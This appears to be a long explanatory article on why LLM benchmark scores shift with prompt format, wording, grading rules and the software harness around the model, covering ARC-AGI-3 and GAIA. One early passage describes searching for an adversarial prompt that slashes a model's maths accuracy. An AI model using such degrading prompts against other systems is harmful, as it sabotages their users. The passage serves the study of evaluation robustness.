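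Other experiments found that optimised prompts transfer less reliably between models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tried prompts for chess puzzles on models other than the ones they were written for. Scores rose in 31 of 49 pairings and fell in 16. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), swapping prompts among 11 models on a language reasoning test lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. It is therefore worth comparing the old optimised prompt with a plain one after changing models, and users may have to run the search again.

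Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, searching for a prompt that lowered the score without changing the task. The prompt it found added trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, to an ordinary request for an answer in a fixed format. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%. In most replies, the model copied the placeholder from the format instruction instead of giving a number.

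## Why small changes to a prompt move scores

The trivia about honey came from a deliberate search for a harmful prompt, but ordinary choices of punctuation, layout and wording can also change a score a lot. Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's answers or score when the prompt changes but its meaning does not. Some of this change comes from the model and some from the program that grades the answers, and researchers disagree about how much each contributes.

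### The best and worst of many equivalent formats

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) built FormatSpread, described in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. The program varies only a prompt's layout and searches for the formats that give a model its highest and lowest scores on a task. A format consists of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. A hand-written grammar lists common alternatives, including other separators, capital or small letters, different ways of joining the fields, and option labels such as (A), [A] or Roman numerals.

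Two formats count as equivalent if the same rules of the grammar build both and the descriptors are the same words. These two are equivalent:

```
Passage: <text>        PASSAGE - <text>
Answer: <text>         ANSWER - <text>
```

Replacing "Passage" with "Extract" would break the equivalence. Other rules keep the formats natural. For example, if two fields have the same separator in the original, both separators must change together.

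FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling to avoid testing every format on every question. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy, which narrows as results come in. In each round, it draws a random value from every distribution and tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions. Promising formats get most of the tests, but formats with few results are still tested occasionally. After using half of its allotted tests to find the best format, it looks for the worst by picking the lowest draw instead. With 320 formats and 2,500 questions, it estimated the accuracy gap between the best and worst formats to within 2 points of the true value after 5% of the 800,000 possible tests.

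Sclar and colleagues measured the spread, the highest score minus the lowest across prompt formats, on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five worked examples in the prompt. Their best-known figure is 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B on one task. With ten formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. With 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

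Part of a typical spread may be luck in which questions are on the test. If ten equally good formats each had a true accuracy of 50%, and their marks on the same 1,000 questions had a correlation of 0.5, the best would beat the worst by about 3.4 points on average. Luck cannot explain the largest gaps, some of which came from a single small edit:

| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
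| Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3 | 82.6 |
| Removing the space after a double colon | 41.8 | 61.6 |
| Changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to small letters | 61.4 | 71.4 |
| Changing "Passage" and "Answer" to capitals | 37.2 | 44.1 |

The edits come from four tasks. Capitals lowered the score on one task and raised it on another. In the first task, the model sorts passages into four kinds of stereotype. Random guessing would score about 25%, so a score of 4.3% suggests that the colons pushed the model toward labels that were rarely right.

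A format that suits one model may not suit another, so changing the format can change which model scores higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points with one format, switching to a second format gave the other model a lead of at least 2 points about 14% of the time. In three quarters of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A tester who used only one format could therefore have reported either model as clearly better, depending on the format.

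### Changing one character or one word

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character separating the worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters, including the line break, comma, hash sign and question mark. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Worst separator | Best separator | Spread |
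|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 | 52.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.5 | 65.0 | 23.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.8 | 60.2 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.2 | 80.2 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 78.6 | 45.6 |

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so these differences are far too large to be due to chance. GPT-4o's spread is misleading, however, because it did exceptionally badly with the question mark, which accounts for more than half of the variance in its scores. Its average over all the separators was 69.3%. The effect also depends on the test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, the four open models had spreads of only 2 to 10 points.

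Rewording a prompt also affects scores. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite whole questions, along with any answer options, either by replacing words with synonyms or by keeping the words and changing the sentence structure, for instance from active to passive. Across 23 models, synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, and structural changes lowered it by 1.6.

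Some of the synonyms removed information from the questions. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the right answer changed from "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". A student who knew the theory by name could hesitate over that too. The rewriting model had instructions to keep technical terms but did not always follow them. The 7.7 points therefore reflect both sensitivity to wording and some loss of information. The smaller effect of sentence structure is better evidence of how models handle questions with the same meaning.

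Both studies found that model rankings could change. Su and colleagues could put any of the three smaller models first on MMLU by choosing the separator. Kostić and colleagues report that rankings on complex tasks were unstable under both kinds of rewriting.

### How a small change reaches the answer

Models learn from text in which layout carries information. A line break between two examples, for instance, usually marks the start of a new item. Su and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of keys with their values and asked for the value of one key. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 95%, depending on the separator. They also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it computes the next one. Attention to the right key was 25% higher with a line break than with a space.

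Stating in the prompt which character separated the examples raised Qwen2.5 7B's average MMLU score by 14 points, so part of the loss came from prompts that left the boundaries between examples unclear.

Models also assign higher probabilities to some answers for reasons unrelated to the question. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) describes a 2021 test in which Zhao and colleagues replaced the question with "N/A" and recorded the probability of each answer. Any difference between those probabilities had to come from the layout, the examples or the model's training.

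The order of the answer options may matter even more than wording. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) asked four families of models the same questions in many versions. On average, 91% of the answers to a question matched the most common answer when the question was paraphrased, but only 41% did when the options were reordered. The 41% may be too low, because the paper describes converting substituted labels, such as numbers, back to the original letters, but doesn't describe doing the same for reordered options. Without that step, a model that always chose the same correct option would look inconsistent, because the option's letter changes.

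Tokenisation is another possible cause. Kostić and colleagues cite Chai and colleagues (2024), who argue that nearly identical strings can become different sequences of tokens, and that the difference carries through the whole computation. Models also split text differently. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* that Llama 2 7B splits "Elements" into two tokens, while Qwen3-8B keeps it whole. The same edit can therefore be a larger change for one model than for another. The 20-point gain from removing a space in Sclar and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation but does not prove it, because the edit also changed how familiar the layout was.

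A shift in the probabilities changes the answer more easily when the options are close. At temperature 0, if A has a probability of 51% and B has 49%, moving 2 percentage points from A to B changes the answer. If A has 95%, the same shift leaves the answer unchanged. On a test with many near-ties, small shifts will therefore change many answers.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, explain why two prompts with the same meaning move the probabilities at all. A network passes text through a series of layers, and after each layer its internal state is a long list of numbers. For two similar prompts, the change in the logarithm of an answer's probability has an approximate upper limit:

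|change in log P(answer)| ≤ G × D

D is the distance between the two internal states, and G measures how steeply the log-probability changes as the state moves. The bound is a first-order approximation, which treats the curve as a straight line near the starting point. If G is 0.02 and D is 10, the log-probability can change by at most 0.2. An answer with a probability of 50% would then stay between about 41% and 61%, a range wide enough to reverse a close choice.

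In an image classifier that Liu and Chu examined for comparison, pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the network. In Llama 3.2 3B, prompts with the same meaning moved apart, from a distance near zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. G fell over the same layers, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. When they forced the two internal states to match at one layer, the model became less sensitive.

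This account shows that current models have no mechanism that reliably brings equivalent prompts together. It does not predict which prompt will do better, because a high limit allows a large change but does not cause one. The straight-line approximation is less reliable at large distances. The language models tested had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

A small change to a prompt can have a large effect if it changes the first tokens of the reply, because every later token depends on them. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, asked Qwen3-8B to put its answer to a mathematics problem in a marked box without explanation, with a limit of 50 tokens. With one prompt, 91% of the replies contained no box and accuracy was 5.1%. When the test harness wrote the opening of the reply, every reply contained a box and accuracy rose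 to 31.6%. The first few words largely decided the score in this test because a model that starts by explaining will use up the 50 tokens before it reaches an answer.

### When a model copies the answer template

Westerhoff and colleagues also used a prompt with the instruction to output only the final answer, "formatted strictly as `\boxed{ANSWER}`", where ANSWER was meant as a placeholder. On 10,000 mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B repeated the template verbatim in 43.8% of its outputs instead of giving a number.

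The researchers then added one worked example, "What is 1+1?", with the answer 2 in a box. The share of copied templates fell to 0.02%. An example this simple cannot have taught the model any mathematics, so the higher scores below come from better formatting.

| Model | Accuracy with the instruction only | With one worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.7 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | 33.7 |
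| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 19.4 | 19.2 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 16.3 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.5 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.1 | 22.6 |

The same instruction caused different faults in different models. Qwen3-32B almost never copied the template, but 98% of its replies had no box because it wrote out its reasoning and reached the 50-token limit. The largest model ranked fifth of six with the instruction alone and second with the example added.

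Qwen3-8B seems to have copied the template more often on harder problems. With the instruction alone, it got about 40% of its real attempts right. Had it solved the problems where it copied the template at the same rate, its score would have risen by about 17 points, but adding the example raised it by only 11.6. One possible reason is that no single number has a high probability on a hard problem, so the word already in the prompt can more easily be the most likely output.

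In these cases the model gave no answer at all, so even a more flexible marking program would have scored them as wrong. The prompt changed what the model wrote, but not how well it could do mathematics.

Such a fault can make an unrelated method look effective. Westerhoff and colleagues found it while repeating an experiment by Li and colleagues, who had trained a small network to choose which of a model's layers to skip or repeat for each question. The method had appeared to improve accuracy, but in the repeated experiment it did so only where it repaired the answer format, and using the same choice of layers for every question worked better. When the prompt included the worked example, neither approach improved accuracy on a single attempt.

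### How much of the sensitivity is a grading error

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks and scored the answers in two ways. First, they applied the traditional rules, which for multiple-choice questions meant comparing the probabilities of the options. Then they used a language model to check whether each reply meant the same thing as the correct answer, given the question.

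On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates under the traditional rule, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The model's answers were evidently correct about as often under every template, but the rule missed correct answers when a template changed where or how they appeared. Verma's measurements on MMLU showed the same kind of error.

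A carefully written marking program can be as consistent as a judge. For mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognised equivalent expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5. The models then ranked in almost the same order with every template, whether the program or the judge marked the answers.

Rankings elsewhere became steadier with the judge but not always stable. Hua and colleagues compared the rankings from each pair of templates using Spearman's rank correlation. With the judge, the average correlation for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA-Diamond. The paper's main figure for GPQA-Diamond, 0.90, also includes three commercial models. Adding clearly stronger models raises the correlation because a change of template is unlikely to reverse a large gap.

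The same paper provides the strongest evidence that grading alone doesn't explain the score changes. Human annotators marked the answers to 300 questions, each asked with all 12 templates. The 12 answers were all right or all wrong on 73% of the questions and mixed on the other 27%. On GPQA-Diamond, 48% were mixed. Hua and colleagues present this as high agreement, which is fair for the average score, and one odd answer out of 12 is enough to make a question count as mixed. But no marking rule can remove these differences, because people read every answer.

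Kostić and colleagues' results also hold under more lenient scoring. On SQuAD, a reading test, swapping in synonyms lowered GPT-5 mini's rate of exact matches by 4.0 points and its score for answers with a similar meaning by 1.6. All 23 models lost points on both measures.

The extreme results from the study of separators are harder to trust. Llama 3.1 8B scored at most 47.7% on ARC-Challenge with any of Su and colleagues' separators, but averaged 82.6% with Hua and colleagues' judge. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 69.7% and 90.3%. Su and colleagues chose a simple testing procedure that was not meant to maximize scores. It probably missed many correct answers or prevented the models from giving them, which could also have exaggerated the separator's effect.

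The scoring method also affected how much small edits mattered in FormatSpread's tests. A single small edit moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases when the program looked for an exact match at the start of the reply, and in 11% when it compared the probabilities of the valid options. Hua and colleagues recommend a different kind of judge, so even the lower figure may overstate the models' real sensitivity.

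A model acting as judge also has a prompt, so its scores may be sensitive to small changes in that prompt. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark for measuring this sensitivity. Hua and colleagues checked their ARC-Challenge results with a second judge and got nearly the same averages. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose scores had a standard deviation across templates of 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 points when GPT-4o mini judged them.

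Grading errors explain many of the largest swings in average scores, especially when the grading program reads the model's probabilities instead of its written answer. They do not explain why a model's answers to individual questions change, or why it sometimes gives no answer.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Larger models are steadier by some measures and not by others. Qin and colleagues examined 50 open models by hiding different combinations of words in a question and recording how the model's score for the right answer changed. From this they calculated how much each combination contributed to the score. In "He is a green hand", for instance, "green" and "hand" together mean "beginner", which neither word means alone. The researchers then made a trivial change to the rest of the prompt and calculated the contributions again.

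The contributions changed less in larger models, in instruction-tuned models, and when prompts included worked examples. But even when the final answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important contributions reversed direction or changed by more than a factor of two. So the measure can detect instability that has not yet affected an answer, but a better result on it does not guarantee a steadier score.

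Tests give mixed results on whether larger models' scores vary less with the prompt. In Su and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 70B had a smaller spread in scores than the 8B version on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but a larger one on CommonsenseQA (40 points for the 70B model and 29 for the 8B). Sadrieh cites Cao and colleagues (2024), who found that the standard deviation across prompts rose from 13.3 points for the 7B Llama 2 chat model to 15.6 for the 70B one. The 70B model scored about 9% with its worst prompt and 55% with its best.

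A weak model can seem less sensitive to prompt changes because its score has little room to fall. Replacing words in MMLU questions with synonyms lowered the scores of Llama models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters by 0.9, 7.0, 8.1 and 9.3 points, respectively. The 1B model had scored 25.7% on the original questions, about the same as random guessing. The 3B and 8B models each lost about 21% of their original margin above guessing, and the 70B model lost 17%. By this measure the 70B model was slightly less sensitive than the 3B and 8B models, although it lost the most points.

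The same experiment is the best evidence on reasoning models, which showed no clear advantage. The reasoning models GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss 120B lost 9.3 and 9.7 points, compared with 8.3 for GPT-4.1 mini, which is not a reasoning model. All three lost 15% to 17% of the points they had scored above chance. Reasoning cannot restore information that a bad synonym has removed, so a test with more careful rewriting might show a difference. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

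### Spread, standard deviation and consistency

Studies measure prompt sensitivity in different ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. The spread is the gap between the scores of the best and worst prompts, and it tends to grow as testers try more prompts. In Sclar and colleagues' tests, about 17% of tasks could be expected to have a spread at least 5 points wider with 20 formats than with 10. A spread from 320 formats is therefore not comparable with one from 12. The standard deviation uses every prompt's score, so adding prompts doesn't automatically raise it, but it can hide a rare failure such as GPT-4o's with the question mark.

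Both are calculated from average scores and can miss changes to individual answers. Suppose that a model answers four true/false questions with four equivalent prompts:

| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% |
| B | wrong | wrong | right | right | 50% |
| C | right | wrong | right | wrong | 50% |
| D | wrong | right | wrong | right | 50% |

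The model's answer to every question depends on the prompt, but the model looks stable because the spread and standard deviation of its scores are both zero.

Per-question consistency detects this. Kamal and colleagues define it for a question i as

Cᵢ = (number of times the most common answer appears) / (number of prompts)

Each question in the example has a consistency of 2/4, or 0.5, the lowest possible value with two answers and four prompts. A model that always gave the same answer would score 1 even if that answer was wrong, so consistency has to be reported with accuracy.

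Real results often resemble a milder version of the example, as when Meincke and colleagues compared polite and commanding wordings. Sadrieh measured the sources of variability in individual results for four models. On average, 54% of the variability came from how particular phrasings combined with particular questions, and a single template was rarely the best or worst for all four models.

Models' answers are even less consistent when a question has no right answer. In Kamal and colleagues' tests, consistency averaged over all the kinds of change was 0.85 for factual questions and 0.79 for questions about values and political opinions. If a survey asks a model for its views using only one wording, the results may therefore reflect that wording.

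### Testing with many prompts

Multi-prompt evaluation scores a model on many equivalent prompts instead of one. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) made an early case for it. According to Sadrieh, they collected 6.5 million results from 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing an instruction changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

Testing 100 prompts on 1,000 questions requires 100,000 answers. PromptEval, a method by Polo and colleagues (2024), estimates how accuracy is distributed across prompts from fewer answers. Suppose a tester runs each prompt on only 50 random questions, for 5,000 answers in total. A prompt's average on 50 questions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, partly because some prompts happen to get easier questions. But each question is answered with about five different prompts, which shows roughly how hard it is. A statistical model can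 estimate the difficulty of the questions and the quality of the prompts together, and correct each prompt's score for the questions it received.

Such a correction works best when the same questions are hard with every prompt. Sadrieh found that much of the variability is specific to particular pairs of prompts and questions, so some noise will remain. This noise partly averages out over many questions, so the method is better for estimating the overall distribution than for predicting one answer.

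FormatSpread saves computation for a different purpose, which is to find the highest and lowest scores across prompts. It concentrates its tests on the prompts that seem best or worst, so it gives little information about the scores in between.

The best summary to report depends on who will use the model. The mean score across prompts estimates what a user would get from a reasonable but untested prompt, if the test prompts resemble the ones people write. It is also the fairest single figure for comparing two models, if both receive the same prompts.

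The score on the worst prompt matters when the developer cannot control the wording, as with a public chatbot that gives medical advice. Testers should check that prompt for faults, such as a copied template, before using its score to judge the model. The minimum of many noisy scores will also be too low, just as the maximum will be too high. A low percentile, such as the score that 95% of prompts exceed, is less affected by a single outlier.

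The best prompt's score, once confirmed on new questions, indicates what someone could achieve by tuning the wording. It is the relevant figure for a safety tester who wants to know what a determined user could get from the model. A developer whose product always sends requests in one fixed format needs none of these summaries. Sclar and colleagues point out that such a developer can reasonably choose a single format that works well enough, and the score with that format is the one that matters.

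## How the software around a model changes its score

The harness can change a model's score even when the wording of the instructions is fixed. On a task with many steps, it supplies most of the prompt, because each call to the model includes a history the harness has assembled. What it keeps, cuts or adds can matter more than anything the user typed.

### What a harness does on each turn

Most harnesses for tasks with several steps run some version of this loop:

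```
history = [instructions, list of tools, task]
repeat until the budget is used up:
    if history is too long: shorten it
    reply = model(history)
    if reply contains a final answer: return it
    if reply contains no valid action: ask again
    result = run the action
    add reply and result to history
```

Choices in the software around a model can affect its score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* describes a program that lets a model play simple computer games. The model may reply in ordinary text that names an available action, or in a structured format that contains exactly one. If a structured reply is malformed, the program prompts the model for another. Without this step, the model could lose a move because of a misplaced comma.

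A reasoning model writes hidden reasoning before each action, and the harness either includes that reasoning in the next prompt or discards it. If the harness discards it, the next prompt contains the model's earlier actions without the reasons for them.

The harness also has to handle histories that outgrow the context window. It can delete the oldest messages (truncation) or replace older text with a shorter summary (compaction). With compaction, the model can keep the main facts from early in a long run, though not every detail.

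### ReAct and designs with separate roles

The standard simple design is ReAct, which Yao and colleagues introduced. The model alternates between reasoning and acting, and the harness adds each result to the history. A model could use this loop to find, for example, how many years the architect of the Sydney Opera House lived after it opened.

| Step | Reasoning | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
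| 1 | The opening year and the architect's name are needed | Search for the building | Opened in 1973; Jørn Utzon |
| 2 | The year of his death is needed | Search for Utzon | Died in 2008 |
| 3 | 2008 − 1973 = 35 | Submit 35 | The run ends |

At step 3, both years are in the model's prompt, so it only has to subtract one from the other. If the harness had deleted the first result, the model would have to search again or guess.

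Other designs divide the work among several prompts, usually to the same model. A planner, actor and rater design is a critique-and-revise loop in which the planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater judges the answer. If the rater rejects it, the planner revises the plan and the actor tries again. A planner-then-executor design is simpler because the model writes one plan without tools, then follows it from a fresh prompt.

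### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much it can matter how the software handles history. It is a set of turn-based games on a two-dimensional grid, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC-AGI-2's puzzles, by contrast, show worked examples. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people without prior knowledge solved all 135 games.

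The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level that a model completes, it is

score = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1

At the benchmark's launch, the human baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that takes 20 actions where this person took 10 scores 25% on the level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio of human to model actions makes differences in efficiency look large, since a model that halves its actions can quadruple its score without completing another level. Later levels count for more in the total score.

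### What the first harness discarded

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model, officially scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the harness, the software around the model. The harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and deductions behind them.

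A model might work out on its twelfth turn that a red tile opens a door, and decide to move left three times to reach it. If the harness keeps the first move but deletes the reasoning, the model sees a slightly different grid on the next turn and has to work out again what the tile does. It may reach a different conclusion and turn back.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The game accepts coordinates from 0 to 63 in each direction, so a full grid has 4,096 cells. At one character per cell, about 42 grids would fill the history. In a long game, the model would therefore lose the evidence for any rule it learned in the first few moves.

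OpenAI reran the 25 public games, retaining the model's reasoning and using compaction instead of truncation. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one sixth as many output tokens. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official results. OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average human tester would score 48% on these games.

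Extra computation is unlikely to explain the gain, because Sol produced far fewer output tokens. It spent less time thinking before each action because it did not have to interpret the game from scratch. Part of the threefold rise in score may come from efficiency on levels Sol could already complete, since taking 41% fewer actions on those levels would be enough to multiply the score by 2.9. Sol also got further than before in the game with six levels.

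OpenAI published scores only for the two settings together, so how much each contributed is unknown. The new harness also allowed 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. OpenAI considers these limits nearly the same, because a grid takes about one token per character in its models.

### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, found an even larger gap in points than OpenAI had measured on its own model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on games that are not public. The Standard harness gives every developer's models the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for managing history, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction.

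The table gives scores in percent and the cost of each run in thousands of dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |

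ARC Prize's policy is to run each test only once, so differences of a few points within the Provider Adapter column mean little. The gap between the harnesses is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is at least 36 points at every level of effort.

With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points higher than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Astra should produce little hidden reasoning to retain at that setting, so most of the adapter's advantage there probably came from how it preserved the rest of the history. However, ARC Prize did not test the two features separately.

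With the Standard harness, Astra unexpectedly did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model with hidden reasoning turned off puts more of its working into its visible notes, which this harness keeps. The difference could also be luck, since each setting was run only once.

Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its score by 45 points in the Standard harness and by less than one point in the adapter. In the Standard harness, some of the extra reasoning may have gone into reconstructing what the model had already worked out. But Astra was so close to 100% in the adapter that more reasoning could barely raise its score.

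The adapter was cheaper at every setting, perhaps partly because unsuccessful runs tend to last longer. But it also saved computation when both runs succeeded. ARC Prize compared the 167 cases, including some from public games, in which Astra solved the same game at the same effort in both harnesses. In these cases, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens in total and was about 3.7 times faster.

Astra's notes show how much a model can preserve without these features. The model invented a shorthand for the positions of objects, the controls that moved them and the order of its next actions. One note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. With such notes, Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort, but it had to predict what it would need later.

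### A shared interface or normal conditions

ARC Prize wanted its original leaderboard to measure a model's general intelligence, without help from people who built a harness for the task. It still argues that a future AI with general human-level ability should be able to solve the games through the Standard harness. That harness supplies all the necessary information and gives every model the same interface. OpenAI argues that a test should match the way people use its models. It trains the models with their earlier reasoning kept in the history, and both ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, retain reasoning and use compaction.

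The same interface is harder for some models than for others. If a harness deletes earlier reasoning, a model that learned to rely on it will lose more than one that learned to write full notes. The Standard score therefore partly measures how well a model copes with unfamiliar conditions. Comparisons that use the Provider Adapter have a different weakness, because it combines each model with its developer's software and carries forward reasoning state that outsiders cannot read.

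The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, ruled out harnesses designed for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format after OpenAI published its July results. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, provided testers report them and the cost. He acknowledged that this creates a "potential parity issue" when developers offer different features. ARC Prize now publishes the results from both harnesses under separate labels.

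OpenAI has an interest in the outcome. It makes the models, sells access to the features it recommends, and published its July results five days after a rival had taken the record. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for Anthropic's model. The July results do not establish which model was better, because Sol's 38.3% came from public games and a different harness, while Anthropic's verified score came from games that are not public. Sol's earlier official score on those non-public games was 7.8%.

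The same problem affected reports of Astra's launch. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling with 99.9%, and many reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. That is still a large improvement, and it must come from the weights or other changes in the model.

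The adapter result is more useful for choosing a product, because customers can use its settings and they cost less. The Standard result is a fairer way to compare two models than results from a mixture of harnesses, as long as readers don't treat it as the best either model can do.

### Three harnesses and five models on GAIA

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested whether the structure of the loop matters on more ordinary tasks. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that may require a general assistant to search the web, read files and combine several facts. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2, with three attempts at each. He ran five models in three setups: ReAct, a planner with an actor and a rater, and a planner followed by an executor.

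The table gives accuracy at Level 2 in percent, with failed runs counted as wrong. The scores in brackets exclude runs affected by a software fault and are calculated from Starace's counts.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 (50.7) | 22.5 (24.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 (74.4) | 59.7 (71.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 (83.7) | 65.5 (82.4) |
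| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

For Opus 4.7, the gap between the best and worst harness is 14 points counting every failed run and 28 points excluding runs that hit a software fault. The fault occurred when Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own library did not recognise. The harness then sent the damaged record back with the next request, and the service rejected it. Starace links some of these errors to the harness shortening the message history. The harness had removed an earlier message containing a web address, and the tool would not open an address that was no longer in the prompt.

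Neither figure for Opus is quite right. One counts the 43 faulty runs in its best harness as wrong, even though other software caused the fault. The other excludes those runs, which may leave out harder questions that ReAct still had to answer, since the fault occurred when models fetched web pages. If Opus had succeeded on those 43 runs as often as it did with ReAct, the gap would be about 23 points.

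It is hard to attribute this gap to the loop because the designs had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. The models averaged 22 tool calls per Level 2 attempt with ReAct, compared with 9 and 6 for the others. Some of that difference may come from the browser, because clicking through pages takes more calls than one search.

The two designs with identical tools allow a cleaner comparison. Opus scored 4 points higher with the rater than with the single plan, or about 1 point higher excluding the faulty runs. Most of its 14- or 28-point gap could therefore come from the tools or from having a plan at all. Gemini scored 11 points higher with the single plan than with the rater, while Haiku scored 20 points lower. The structure of the loop can clearly matter, but the same structure may help one model and hurt another.

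Haiku's low score may be partly due to the format of its answers. GAIA's marking program requires a short exact answer, and the rater checks the format but the simpler design does not. Starace's results include no test of this explanation.

Starace also switched reasoning off for every model, although he had planned to leave it on. A separate planning step may help more when a model has no hidden reasoning of its own, so the results are better evidence about these models without reasoning than about the models as people normally use them.

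He had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. At Level 1, excluding the faulty runs, the gaps did shrink, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. A strong model can answer an easy question with almost any harness, but a poor harness has more chances to interfere on a harder one.

### How large the effect is elsewhere

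Some gaps on coding tests are similarly large. Starace cites *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software projects. The 29-point gap reflects every difference between the two conditions, so it cannot show how much any one harness feature contributes. The model also dates from 2024.

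GPT-5.5 is a counterexample. Its scores with the best and worst harnesses in Starace's experiment differed by 4 points at Level 1 and 6 at Level 2, despite the unequal tools. These gaps are probably slight overestimates, since they compare the best and worst of three noisy scores. At Level 2, adding a planner and rater improved on ReAct by less than 2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

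According to Starace, Gringras (2026) compared six leading models in four configurations, using 62,808 results, and found that the configuration had only a small effect on measured safety when the test format stayed the same. Ndzomga (2026) examined 33 harnesses on eight benchmarks and found that changing the harness made exact scores harder to predict but left the ranking of systems stable.

### Restored information, better working or knowledge of the task

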